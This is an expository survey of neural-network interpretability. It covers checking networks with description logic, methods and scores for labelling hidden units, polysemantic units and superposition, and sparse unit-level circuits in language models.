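| Happiness | cheek raiser or lip corner puller | 0 | 0 | 1 | 32 | 255 |
| Happiness | cheek raiser and lip corner puller | 6 | 15 | 23 | 98 | 255 |
| Happiness | lip corner puller | 0 | 0 | 1 | 35 | 255 |
| Anger | brow lowerer, upper lid raiser, lid tightener or lip tightener | 5 | 6 | 7 | 44 | 212 |

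The lip corner puller is the muscle used for smiling. All 255 typical happy faces show it to at least degree 2/5, and all but one reach 3/5. Because of that one face, the statement "typical happy faces show the lip corner puller" has degree 2/5. At 4/5, the statement has 35 counterexamples among the 255 faces.

The strict version, "happy faces show the lip corner puller", fails even at 1/5 because it covers every image to which the network assigns a degree of happiness above 0 after rounding, and at least one of these images shows no sign of the movement.

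A single face can determine the degree, so a second measure is useful. Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues also calculate the probability of the lip corner puller given a typical happy face, using a definition of probability for graded concepts. Every typical happy face belongs to happiness to degree 1, so this probability is the average strength of the movement among those faces, which is above 4/5.

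The other rows need more careful reading because a long list of movements joined by "or" is easy to satisfy. This may be why the second statement about surprise has so few counterexamples. The table doesn't show how many faces with other emotions would also satisfy the statements, so we can't tell how much of a good result is specific to the emotion.

### Every possible face

Entailment required a smaller network, partly because the solver has to account for every connection, and the network above has about 2.9 million. The researchers trained the smaller network on 8,835 images to separate happiness from other emotions. It is the network with 2,201 weighted rules from the previous section, and it has the same 17 inputs and hidden layers of 50 and 25 sigmoid units. Its F1 score was 0.831.

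They tested two of the statements about happiness. Over this network's test set of 2,651 images, 390 of them typical happy faces, both statements hold at 3/5 and fail at 4/5. Entailment gave these results:

| Required degree | Inner brow raiser, cheek raiser, lip corner puller or dimpler | Cheek raiser or lip corner puller |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | holds (minutes) | holds |
| 2/5 | no answer in hours | not reported |
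| 3/5 | no answer in hours | fails |
| 4/5 | fails (seconds) | fails, since it fails at 3/5 |

The solving times for the first statement make sense. At 1/5, a counterexample must have all four movements at 0, which leaves 6¹³ combinations of the other 13 inputs, or about 13 billion. At 2/5, each of the four movements can also be 1/5, so there are 16 times as many candidates as at 1/5. At 3/5, there are 81 times as many as at 1/5. At 4/5 there are even more, but the solver can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample.

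On unrescaled inputs, which were generally lower, the solver found the exact boundary for the first statement. It showed within minutes that the statement holds at 1/5 and within seconds that it fails at 2/5.

The most interesting result is that the second statement fails at 3/5. The solver found an input that the network rates as typically happy although the cheek raiser and the lip corner puller are both at 2/5 or below. No image in the test set has this property. However, the counterexample is a list of 17 numbers and may not match any real face. One should also run it through the original network to check that rounding did not create it.

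The researchers assumed that three movements, the nose wrinkler, the upper lip raiser and the chin raiser, are incompatible with happiness, so they added a rule that set them to 0 to exclude implausible faces. This rule divided the number of input combinations by 216. The solver could then prove the first statement at 3/5 and the second at 2/5, although it still needed hours. These proofs cover only faces without the three movements, so they depend on the assumption being right.

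Model checking and entailment therefore complement each other. A test set samples faces that people actually make, but it can miss rare cases. Entailment covers all combinations of rounded inputs, and it gives a bizarre face as much weight as an ordinary one. Model checking can also suggest the highest degree worth trying to prove.

### How large a network can be

The solver's difficulties came partly from the size of the network, which the researchers chose to match their 2023 tests of the solver. They report that a smaller network, with a single hidden layer of 8 units, achieves similar accuracy on happiness. It has about 150 rules, and the solver checks the same statements in a few seconds, even though the number of possible inputs is unchanged.

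In those tests, Alviano and colleagues generated networks with random weights and two hidden layers, ten of each size. For each one, the solver had 30 minutes to decide whether typical instances of the output have at least one of the first two inputs at 0.5 or more. These are the results for the faster of their two main encodings:

| Units | Weighted rules | Solved with 5 degrees | Average time if solved | Solved with 10 degrees |
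|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 580 | 9 of 10 | 139 seconds | 4 of 10 |
| 100 | 2,360 | 6 of 10 | 30 seconds | 5 of 10 |
| 200 | 9,520 | 7 of 10 | 79 seconds | 5 of 10 |
| 400 | 38,240 | 6 of 10 | 309 seconds | 5 of 10 |

This was a large improvement on the 2022 program, which already struggled with 20 binary inputs and 150 rules. Surprisingly, the solver did almost as well on 400 units as on 100, possibly because many random networks have a counterexample that is easy to find. Proving that a true statement has no counterexample may be much harder, as the experiment on happiness suggests. The test used only ten networks of each size and one kind of question, so the results are a poor guide to how the solver would perform on trained networks.

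### Hidden units in a network that classifies robots

The statements reported for the emotion networks all relate an output to inputs. They don't involve hidden units, although the larger network has 3,600. Giordano and Theseider Dupré did check hidden units in their 2022 study, but that network had only three.

"Assigning a Concept and a Preference Relation to Each Hidden Unit of a Deep Network" uses the MONK's problems, a set of tasks from 1991 for comparing learning algorithms. Each task is to classify robots by six features, such as head shape, body shape and jacket colour, encoded as 17 binary inputs. There are 432 possible robots. In the first problem, a robot belongs to the class if its jacket is red or its head and body have the same shape. The network trained on this problem classifies every robot correctly.

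An entailment check confirmed in under 10 seconds that typical instances of the output satisfy this definition. The statement no longer holds if we drop either the red jacket or the case where head and body are both octagonal. Some typical robots therefore satisfy the definition only because of their red jacket, and others only because of their octagonal head and body.

The second network learned the third problem from data with some wrong labels, and it fails to recognize some robots that belong to the class. With n = 1, every degree rounds to 0 or 1, so these robots count as typical non-members even though they satisfy the definition. The statement "typical non-members don't satisfy the definition" is therefore false. With n = 5 it is true, probably because the network's output for these robots is low but not close enough to 0 to make them typical non-members.

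For the three hidden units of the first network, h1, h2 and h3, the researchers verified one statement each. The last column, which follows from the features, shows how many of all possible robots fit the description:

| Unit | Typical instances have | Robots that fit |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | a red jacket, or neither a round head nor a round body | 252 of 432 |
| h2 | a red jacket, or neither an octagonal head nor an octagonal body | 252 of 432 |
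| h3 | a jacket that is not red, or a square head or body | 384 of 432 |

All three statements hold to degree 1 for n = 1, 3, 5 and 9. The result for n = 1 is the most informative, because every activation above 0.5 then rounds to 1. The statement about h1 therefore covers every robot that activates h1 above 0.5, not just the one that activates it most. Together, the statements imply that if a robot without a red jacket activates both h1 and h2 above 0.5, its head and body must both be square, because neither can be round or octagonal.

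These are real findings about hidden units, but they do not establish what each unit responds to. The description for h3 excludes only 48 robots. Each statement also covers only one direction. Robots that strongly activate h1 fit its description, but many robots that fit the description might not activate h1 at all. Ruling this out would require checking that robots fitting the description are also typical instances of h1.

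Because there are only 432 robots, model checking could answer all of these questions without rounding. It is harder to think of a description to check, since neither procedure generates one.

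## How a hidden unit gets a label people can read

The concept name C₅₇ stands for whatever activates unit 57, whether that is dog faces, the colour green or something nobody has a word for. But a label such as "dog faces" can be wrong, because it picks out a set of images independently of the network, and we can check whether the unit's activations match that set.

An extensional definition of a concept lists everything the concept applies to, and an intensional definition gives the properties a thing must have to fall under it. The activations of unit 57 define C₅₇ extensionally over the chosen domain. To label the unit, someone has to find an intensional definition that picks out the same things and that people can use. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively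 about it.

For the three hidden units of the robot network, the researchers had to supply the descriptions themselves. That isn't practical for thousands of units, so other researchers have written programs that propose and score labels.

### Three meanings of a label

Suppose a program labels unit 57 "pet", and the unit has these activations on ten images:

| Poodle | Beagle | Cat | Sofa | Horse | Terrier | Car | Tree | Boat | Bridge |
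|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |

The label could be a statement about:

- *The top of the ordering.* The images that activate the unit most show pets, or T(C₅₇) ⊑ Pet. This is true, because the typical instance is the poodle.
- *A threshold.* The activation is above some cut-off for pets and below it for everything else. With a cut-off of 0.5 this is only partly true, because the sofa is above it and the terrier is below.
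- *The whole ordering.* Pets tend to rank above other things. This is mostly true. There are 24 ways to pair a pet with something else, and the pet ranks higher in 22 of them.

The statement about the top is the easiest to satisfy. It also holds for "poodle", "dog" and "animal", and it would still hold if every pet except the poodle moved to the bottom.

### Matching units to regions of an image

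Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, label units in convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at many positions in an image. Each unit therefore has a grid of activations for every image instead of a single number. The method needs images in which people have already marked what each region shows. Bau and colleagues assembled such a collection, called Broden, with labels that range from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. The procedure has four steps:

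1. Record the unit's activation at every position in every image.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and mark the regions above it.
3. For each label, divide the area where the marked and labelled regions overlap by the area that at least one of them covers. This score is the *intersection over union*, or IoU.
4. Give the unit the label with the highest IoU.

We can compute the same score for unit 57 with whole images in place of regions. The unit exceeds the cut-off of 0.5 on four images, and four images show pets. Three images are in both sets and five are in at least one, so the IoU for "pet" is 3/5 = 0.6.

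Real units score far lower. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its best IoU exceeds 0.04. If the marked and labelled areas are the same size, they need to overlap by about 8% of that size.

Raters looked at 15 image patches that strongly activate a unit and judged whether its label describes most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, they accepted 71% of the program's labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. These figures exclude units whose human description raters had already rejected, about a quarter of the units in the last layer and two fifths in the first. It also isn't always possible to tell from the top patches which label is right. For one unit, the program chose "crosswalk" and a person had written "horizontal lines".

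#### Labels with "and", "or" and "not"

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) allows a label to be a logical formula. Network Dissection labels one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-term formula that includes pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields raises the IoU to 0.17, and the unit turns out to respond to sports fields in general. Across the 512 units in that unit's layer, the mean IoU rises from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten terms.

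A formula can fit a unit without telling people what it responds to. The program found that "cradle or autobus or fire escape" roughly matches the images that activate one unit. The formula looks like nonsense, but Mu and Andreas noticed that the images all contain vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

The search is another source of error. Joining 1,105 labels by "and", "or" or "and not" gives about 12 billion formulas of three terms, so Mu and Andreas use *beam search*, which keeps the ten best formulas of each length and extends only those. This search can miss a good combination of two labels that score badly alone. Suppose snow and dogs each appear in 40 images, both appear together in 10, and a unit responds to exactly those 10. Each label alone has an IoU of 0.25, but "snow and dog" has an IoU of 1. If ten other labels have an IoU of 0.3, the search drops both snow and dogs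 after the first step.

*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents the first method guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU, and reports cases where beam search misses it. Even the best formula can describe a unit poorly if the labels don't include what the unit responds to.

### Separating strong activations from weak ones

Pascal Hitzler's group at Kansas State University looks for labels written in description logic, the same family of languages that Giordano and Theseider Dupré use. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach for hidden units. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) tested it on a layer of 64 units in a network that classifies scenes.

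The program takes images that activate a unit to at least 80% of its maximum as positive examples, and images that activate it to at most 20% as negative examples. It links the objects in each image to a hierarchy of about 2 million classes drawn from Wikipedia. *Concept induction* then searches for a class that includes the positive examples and excludes the negative ones. A class's score, called coverage, is the share of examples it sorts correctly.

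For unit 57, the positive examples are the poodle and the beagle, and the negative ones are the tree, the boat and the bridge. "Dog", "pet" and "animal" all have a coverage of 1 because the five images in between, which could distinguish them, are not used.

Dalal and colleagues then check each label on new images from a web search. They confirm a label if at least 80% of the images found with it activate the unit at all. For one unit labelled "cross_walk", 89% of these images (165 of 186) activated the unit, compared with 29% of the images found with other labels. A unit that every image activates would pass this check for any label, so they also test statistically whether images found with the label activate the unit more than other images do.

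| Method | Units with a confirmed label | Also pass the statistical test | Distinct labels that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 of 64 | 19 | 19 |
| GPT-4, given lists of the objects in the images | 27 of 64 | 25 | 12 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 of 64 | 8 | 5 |

CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a network trained on images and text, to score how well each image matches each of 20,000 common English words, then compares those scores with a unit's activations. Dalal and colleagues judge concept induction the best of the three methods because it produces the most distinct labels and people can follow its reasoning, although GPT-4 labelled more units. With each method, more than half of the units had no label that passed both checks.

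### Scoring the whole ordering

INVERT, the method that Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) present in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, fits most closely with preference relations because it scores a label by the ordering itself. The score is the AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a random stimulus with the label activates the unit more than a random stimulus without it:

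AUC = (pairs in which the labelled stimulus ranks higher) / (all pairs of one labelled and one unlabelled stimulus)

An AUC of 1 means that every labelled stimulus ranks above every unlabelled one, and 0.5 is chance level. The AUC depends only on the order of the activations, so rescaling a ReLU unit doesn't change it. INVERT needs only a list of labels for each image, not marked regions.

For unit 57, four possible labels have these scores:

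| Label | Images with it | AUC | IoU, cut-off 0.5 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 1 | 9/9 = 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Dog | 3 | 18/21 = 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Pet | 4 | 22/24 = 0.917 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Animal | 5 | 23/25 = 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

"Pet" has the highest IoU, while "poodle" has the highest AUC, because a label with a single image gets a perfect AUC if that image activates the unit most. Bykov and colleagues know about this bias towards narrow labels, and let the user set a minimum share of images that a label must cover. With a minimum of 20%, "animal" has the highest AUC by a small margin.

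The last column gives the probability of an AUC at least this far from 0.5, in either direction, if the label had nothing to do with the ordering. A single image out of ten would come first or last by chance one time in five, so the perfect score for "poodle" is weak evidence. This significance test is an advantage over IoU, but it is valid only for a label chosen in advance, and INVERT picks the best of 1,473 labels in its main experiments. If a unit ranked the images at random, about 74 of those labels would still be significant at the 5% level, and formulas add many more.

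#### How narrow labels behave on real units

For unit 88 of an image classifier called ResNet18, a higher minimum share gives a broader label and a lower AUC:

| Label | Share of images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Recreational vehicle, trailer truck or garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.960 |
| Recreational vehicle or truck, but not pickup | 0.7% | 0.923 |
| Public transport or motor vehicle, but not car | 1.6% | 0.823 |

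Only 150 of the domain's 50,000 images have the narrowest label. With an AUC of 0.96, an average of 4% of the other images, or about 2,000, rank above a labelled one. Most of the images near the top could therefore show something else, despite the high AUC.

The two scores differ as much for real units as for unit 57. In the last convolutional layer of another ResNet18, the single labels with the highest AUC have an average AUC of 0.90 and an average IoU of 0.006, far below the 0.04 that Bau and colleagues require of a detector. The labels with the highest IoU have an average AUC of 0.84 and an average IoU of 0.058.

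AUC can also reveal units that signal a concept by being inactive. If a unit is inactive only for faces, "face" has an AUC of 0. INVERT can use "not face" as a label, but its standard settings rule out labels that cover more than half of the images, so it could not give this unit that label if faces are rare. AUC also depends on how ties are counted. Bykov and colleagues count a tie as a loss for the labelled stimulus, so a unit that never activates scores 0 for every label, even though it ranks no stimulus above another. Counting each tie as half a win would give 0.5.

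#### Do the labels hold up?

Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on output units because their correct labels are known. In three classifiers, INVERT identified the correct class out of 1,000 for 73% to 87% of the output units, compared with 19% to 20% for Network Dissection. The comparison is slightly biased against Network Dissection, which was run with rectangular boxes around objects instead of exact outlines.

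A harder test used hidden units to classify images from a new dataset. For each of its 46 classes, the researchers chose the hidden unit whose best AUC was for the closest label in the original data, with no further training. Accuracy was 40% to 63%, depending on the network, compared with 2% for guessing and 92% to 98% for a trained output layer. The labels clearly carry over to new images, but using only one unit per class discards much of the information in the layer.

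The researchers also tested ways to combine the activations of several units. To recognise boathouses, they took the minimum of the activations of three units, labelled "boat", "house" and "lakeside", and the result had a higher AUC than any of the three alone. They then compared four combination functions on random formulas over output units. As the formulas grew longer, the minimum and maximum performed better than the product and Łukasiewicz versions. This gives some practical support for Gödel logic, which uses the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or", and which Giordano and Theseider Dupré use in their experiments.

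A unit's label also depends on which labels are available. INVERT first labeled unit 154 of ResNet18 "African chameleon". After the researchers added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, the best label became "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

### Descriptions written by language models

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 units of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, based on text that activates them. With this method, labels no longer have to come from a fixed list. GPT-4 then predicts each unit's activations from its description. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations on ten texts, five that activate the unit most and five chosen at random.

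Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 descriptions with GPT-4 scores of at least 0.8, a level that only 0.6% of the units reach. They wrote new sentences with words that fit each description, and searched a large body of text for other words that activate the unit. On average, 64% of the words that fit the description activated the unit, and 50% of the words that activated it fit the description. These combine into an F1 score of 0.56. Among these 300 descriptions, higher GPT-4 scores did not go with higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1).

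Huang and colleagues explain how a bad description can score so well. Suppose a unit responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong, but the test can detect the error only if "2001" appears in one of the five random texts. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.5%.

The test may be too strict, because it counts any activation above 0, while Bills and colleagues claimed only to describe what activates a unit most. A higher cut-off might well improve the 50% figure, because weak activations on unrelated words would no longer count. It can't improve the 64% figure, because the words in the other 36% don't activate the unit at all.

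### Below the top of the ordering

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, looked at how labels change lower down. They divided each unit's non-zero activations into five bands and searched for the best three-term formula for each. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18, they found many *default labels*, mostly lists of colours such as "black or blue or grey":

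| Band | Units with a default label | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest activations | 93% | 0.27 |
| Second | 37% | 0.15 |
| Third | 1% | 0.12 |
| Fourth | 0% | 0.10 |
| Strongest activations | 0% | 0.09 |

When La Rosa and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks, every band received a default label, meaning one of the labels that fit random activations best. In a trained network, a default label therefore suggests that the band carries no specific concept. Default labels also have the highest IoU in the table, because a common colour and a common range of activation overlap a great deal by chance, so a label with an IoU of 0.27 can be less informative than one with an IoU of 0.09.

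The bands in between usually have specific labels, but these often differ from the top band's label. One unit responds to streets in every band, and the settings become more specific as its activation rises. Another has labels for windmills, closets and amusement parks in different bands. La Rosa and colleagues judged by eye that about 85% of 128 units have unrelated labels across the five bands. Mu and Andreas had earlier found unrelated terms within 31% of labels for the top 0.5% of activations. Units with unrelated labels may need several labels each. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) describes an output unit for grocery stores that also needs several, because it responds to both rows of produce and storefronts.

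Even at a unit's highest activations, its label leaves out most of its behaviour. On average, only 14% of the area above Network Dissection's threshold lies inside regions with the chosen label, and three-term formulas raise this only to 15%. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) also scores labels separately for each activation band, which at least makes such gaps visible.

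### Which scores to trust

By 2025 there were so many ways to score a label that results from different papers were hard to compare. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, wrote 18 scores in a common form, each as a function of two lists: the unit's activations, and whether each input fits the label. They then put every score through two checks:

- *Missing labels.* Remove the label from a random half of the inputs that have it. The label is now too narrow, so its score should fall.
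- *Extra labels.* Add the label to random inputs until twice as many have it. The label is now too broad, and its score should fall again.

A score passes if it falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in both checks, on real units and on idealised ones. In a further test, Oikarinen and colleagues used units with known labels, mainly output units, and measured how well each score separates right labels from wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. These are the results for some of the scores:

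| Score | Falls with missing labels | Falls with extra labels | Right against wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top inputs that fit the label | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| IoU | 94% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| AUC, as in INVERT | 53% | 99.99% | 0.76 |
| Correlation, half top and half random inputs | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

People who judge only a unit's top images can't detect that a label is too broad, since "animal" fits pictures of dogs as well as "dog" does. The mix of top and random texts that Bills and colleagues used has the same problem, though less severely. Correlation over all inputs did best. Five scores passed both checks: IoU, correlation, the F1 score, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare labels better than AUC does.

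INVERT's AUC fails with missing labels because it barely falls when labels are removed. Suppose 150 of 50,000 images have a label and they are the unit's top 150, so the AUC is 1. If 75 of them, chosen at random, lose the label, they join the 49,850 unlabelled images. The AUC falls only to about 0.9992, because each remaining labelled image still outranks nearly all the unlabelled ones. The IoU at a cut-off just below the top 150, however, falls from 1 to 0.5. Requiring a label to cover a minimum share of images, as INVERT does, reduces the problem but does not remove it.

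Some newer methods avoid labelled data by generating the test inputs. *CoSy* (2024), for example, evaluates a label by having an image generator draw what the label describes. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the comparison images may show the same thing without being labelled as such, so missing labels are built into these methods. The methods therefore rely on scores that tolerate missing labels, and such scores don't detect when a label is too narrow. One remedy is to combine generated images with human judgements of the images that activate the unit most. The two approaches catch opposite errors, so together they do less badly than either does alone.

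Passing both checks is a minimum requirement, as Oikarinen and colleagues say. The checks compare a good label with a damaged version for the same unit, but they don't show how high a score must be for the label to be credible. IoU passes both, yet it gives its highest values to the default labels for weak activations. A score therefore needs a baseline from an untrained network, as Heap and colleagues' results also suggest.

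How well a unit can be labeled also depends on the choice of labels. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) replaced object names with measurable image properties, such as edges and textures. They tested each proposed link between a unit and a property on held-out images, using four types of network and five sets of agricultural images. Of 48,013 links, 13,164 (27%) passed. The rate was 40% in the middle layers and 12% in the deep ones. Bau and colleagues had found the deepest layer the easiest to label, but their labels included objects and parts. A deep unit that responds to whole leaves may have no good label among properties such as edges and textures.

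The statistics behind these links are closely related to the AUC. Dalal and colleagues use the Mann–Whitney test, which also supplies INVERT's p-values, and an effect size called Cliff's delta, which equals 2 × AUC − 1 if ties count as half. If a link passes, images with the property tend to activate the unit more than images without it, across the whole ordering. This can be true even if the property is too narrow to describe the unit, and even if most of the unit's strongest activations come from something else.

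## Whether one concept per unit is enough

The logic assigns each unit exactly one concept, and most labelling methods look for one description of that concept. A single description suits a *selective* unit, which responds strongly to only one kind of stimulus. A *polysemantic* unit responds strongly to several unrelated kinds. It still has one concept in the logical sense, since any set of stimuli counts as a concept, but people would need a list to describe it.

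### A unit for cats and cars

Suppose 10% of the images in a domain show a cat, another 10% show a car, and none show both. One unit responds only to cats and cars. Its activations vary slightly and have the same distribution for both, so a random cat image activates it more strongly than a random car image half of the time.

The AUC for "cat" compares a random cat with a random image that has no cat. One in nine of those other images shows a car, so:

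AUC = 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2 ≈ 0.94

"Car" has the same AUC. Either label would beat the average for the best single labels in Bykov and colleagues' tests. A unit that responds to more kinds can do even better if each kind is rare:

| What activates the unit | Label | AUC | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and cars, each 10% of images | Cat | 0.94 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Ten unrelated kinds, each 1% of images | Any one of the ten | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.30 |

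The last two columns treat the unit as either on or off. Both scores fall sharply for the more mixed unit. The AUC rises slightly because it measures how often labelled images outrank the others, and most of the others don't activate the unit at all.

The typical instance is no more reliable. If the domain has as many cats as cars, the top image is a cat with probability one half, so T(C) ⊑ Cat has degree 1 or 0 by chance. The top nine images would almost always reveal the mixture, since all nine would be cats only about once in 500 times. But this works only if cats and cars activate the unit about equally strongly. If cats activate it to between 0.8 and 1 and cars to between 0.6 and 0.8, the top images are all cats and "cat" has a perfect AUC.

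Once someone has proposed "cat", a program can uncover the cars by using the logic to find the typical instances of C ⊓ ¬Cat, which are the best examples of C that are not cats. Here they are all cars, and they activate the unit strongly. The program can then exclude cars too, and continue until the remaining images barely activate the unit. Rounding can also help. If every strong activation rounds to 1, all the cats and cars are typical, so T(C) ⊑ Cat has degree 0 and T(C) ⊑ Cat ⊔ Car has degree 1.

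Methods that give a unit several descriptions differ in which mixtures they can find. Labelling each band of activations separately, as *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* does, would separate cats from cars in the uneven case but not in the even one. Nguyen and colleagues instead group images by similarity. From 50,000 images, they took the 1,000 that most activate a hidden unit, grouped them using the activations of the unit's whole layer, and generated a picture of each group, or "facet". Units in every layer had several facets, and units in higher layers had more.

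However, facets are sometimes related concepts. Red and green peppers are two facets of an output unit for bell peppers, but nobody would call that unit polysemantic. The user also chooses the number of groups in advance, so the method divides even the images of a perfectly selective unit.

### More features than units

A *local* code gives each kind of stimulus its own unit. A *distributed* code represents each kind by a pattern across several units, and each unit belongs to several patterns. The code computers use for text is distributed, because any one bit is on for many characters.

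A distributed code can represent more kinds of stimulus than it has units. Here, four units represent six kinds:

| Kind | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tree | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Boat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Horse | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The network represents more features than it has units, which researchers call *superposition*. A feature is a property of the stimulus, such as the presence of a cat. Every unit in the table is polysemantic, but no information is lost as long as each image shows only one kind. A ReLU unit in the next layer with weights of 1 on units 1 and 2 and a bias of −1 outputs 1 for cats and 0 for everything else. In the logic, C₁ ⊓ C₂ is the concept of a cat.

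The code fails when two kinds appear together. A cat and a lamp switch on all four units, and so do a car and a horse, so the active units don't show which pair is present. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. The potential gain is large, because 1,000 units contain 499,500 pairs.

Polysemantic units can also exist without superposition. Suppose a layer has one unit that responds to cats and cars and another that responds only to cats. The first unit is polysemantic, even though the layer has as many units as features.

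### The argument against single units

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, warn that interpreting single units may be no more meaningful than interpreting arbitrary combinations of them. The argument runs as follows:

1. Networks represent more features than they have units.
2. Features lie along *directions*, which are weighted combinations of units, and these rarely coincide with single units.
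3. So most units have no single concept that people can read.

#### Are there more features than units?

Researchers can't count a network's features directly because they have no agreed list of them. Colin and colleagues write only that there "might" be more features than units. The evidence for this is mostly indirect and comes from units that respond to unrelated things, as most of the units La Rosa and colleagues examined do. Such units are good evidence of mixing but weaker evidence of superposition, since units can be polysemantic without superposition.

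The number of concepts assigned to a unit also depends on vocabulary. Mu and Andreas's long formula for sports fields describes a single concept with a common name. Spratling and Johnson (2004), in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, point out that some definitions of local coding require each unit to have a meaningful label. Under those definitions, if we invent words for what the units respond to, a distributed code becomes local without any change to the network.

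Spratling and Johnson also object to classifying a code as local or distributed by how many units are active. If a network has one unit for each letter, a single letter activates one unit and a pair of letters activates two. The code would then be local for "a" and distributed for "ab". They conclude that a network can simultaneously represent a whole stimulus in a distributed way and its parts locally.

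Even if a network has more features than units, most of its units could still be selective. For example, a layer with 1,000 units and 1,100 features could give 990 features a unit each and represent each of the other 110 by switching on three of the remaining ten units, which allows 120 combinations. The argument must therefore also assume that the mixing is spread across most units. Findings such as those of La Rosa and colleagues support this assumption for some image classifiers.

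#### Do features lie along directions?

A direction assigns each stimulus a score by multiplying every unit's activation by a fixed number and adding up the results:

s(x) = v₁y₁(x) + v₂y₂(x) + … + vₙyₙ(x)

The cat's direction in the table has v = (1, 1, 0, 0). A single unit is the special case in which one entry of v is 1 and the others are 0.

We have good reason to expect networks to use directions, because each unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations. In the network for detecting mirror symmetry, for example, neither hidden unit singles out the symmetric patterns by itself. But the two activations add up to almost 0 for a symmetric pattern and about 1 for any other, so the direction (−1, −1) ranks all 8 symmetric patterns first.

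Not every feature needs to work this way. In Hinton's family trees, neither the ordering of the unit for generation nor its reverse puts the middle generation first, so a direction for the middle generation would have to draw on other units. Units do respond to directions, but those directions may not correspond to things people have words for.

### Can people recognise what directions respond to?

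Colin and colleagues tested this with 80 units from ResNet50, an image classifier. For each unit, they took the 300 images that activate it most and used a method called CRAFT to express the layer's activations as combinations of ten directions. They kept the direction that was strongest in the largest number of those images, then ranked the same 2,900 images twice, once by how strongly each activated the unit and once by how strongly each activated the direction.

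Participants saw nine images that strongly activated either the unit or the direction, and nine that barely activated it. They then chose which of two further images belonged with the strongly activating ones, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers recruited 560 people and analysed 15,720 answers from the 393 who passed the attention and practice checks.

| Experiment | Single units | Directions |
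|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Strong and weak images matched by subject where possible | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Natural images plus computer-generated ones | 74.1% | 80.0% |

All three differences were statistically significant, and the advantage of directions was greater in deeper layers. The matching in the second experiment was meant to keep participants from using a shortcut. If the weak images all show monkeys, participants can reject a monkey without knowing what the unit responds to. Colin and colleagues think the matching only partly solved this problem.

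Directions are easier to read than single units, but participants still scored much better than chance on single units. If we assume that they either recognised the pattern or guessed, they recognised it for 58% of units and 67% of directions in the first experiment, and for 52% and 70% in the second.

The comparison also somewhat favours directions. Each direction is the most common of ten patterns found among a unit's top images, so it may be a cleaner version of what the unit mostly responds to. The other nine patterns could be harder to recognise. Colin and colleagues say that the task measures how visually similar the images in a set are, which is only a loose proxy for understanding.

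They also set the activation along each direction or unit to zero and measured how far the network's class score fell. The score fell significantly more for directions, except in the earliest block of layers. Part of this difference is expected, because removing a direction changes many units at once.

### Evidence in favour of single units

Researchers argued for replacing units with learned features in language models partly because they believed that explaining a behaviour would take far too many units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this belief on sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", after which Llama 3.1 8B should give "does" a higher probability than "do". They estimated how much each unit contributes to this difference, kept the top contributors, and fixed all others at their average activation.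 The units they kept form a *circuit*.

About 200 units were enough to preserve the preference almost completely. When the researchers held only those units fixed, the preference almost disappeared. Circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller.

This result came from using a better method for estimating contributions and from measuring each unit right after its activation function. Earlier comparisons had used values taken after the next set of weights had mixed the units together, and circuits built from those values were about 100 times larger.

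Arora and colleagues also list faults in the learned features. The features only approximate a layer's activations, and the leftover error has no interpretation. A broad feature may split into several narrow ones or lose some of its cases to a narrow one.

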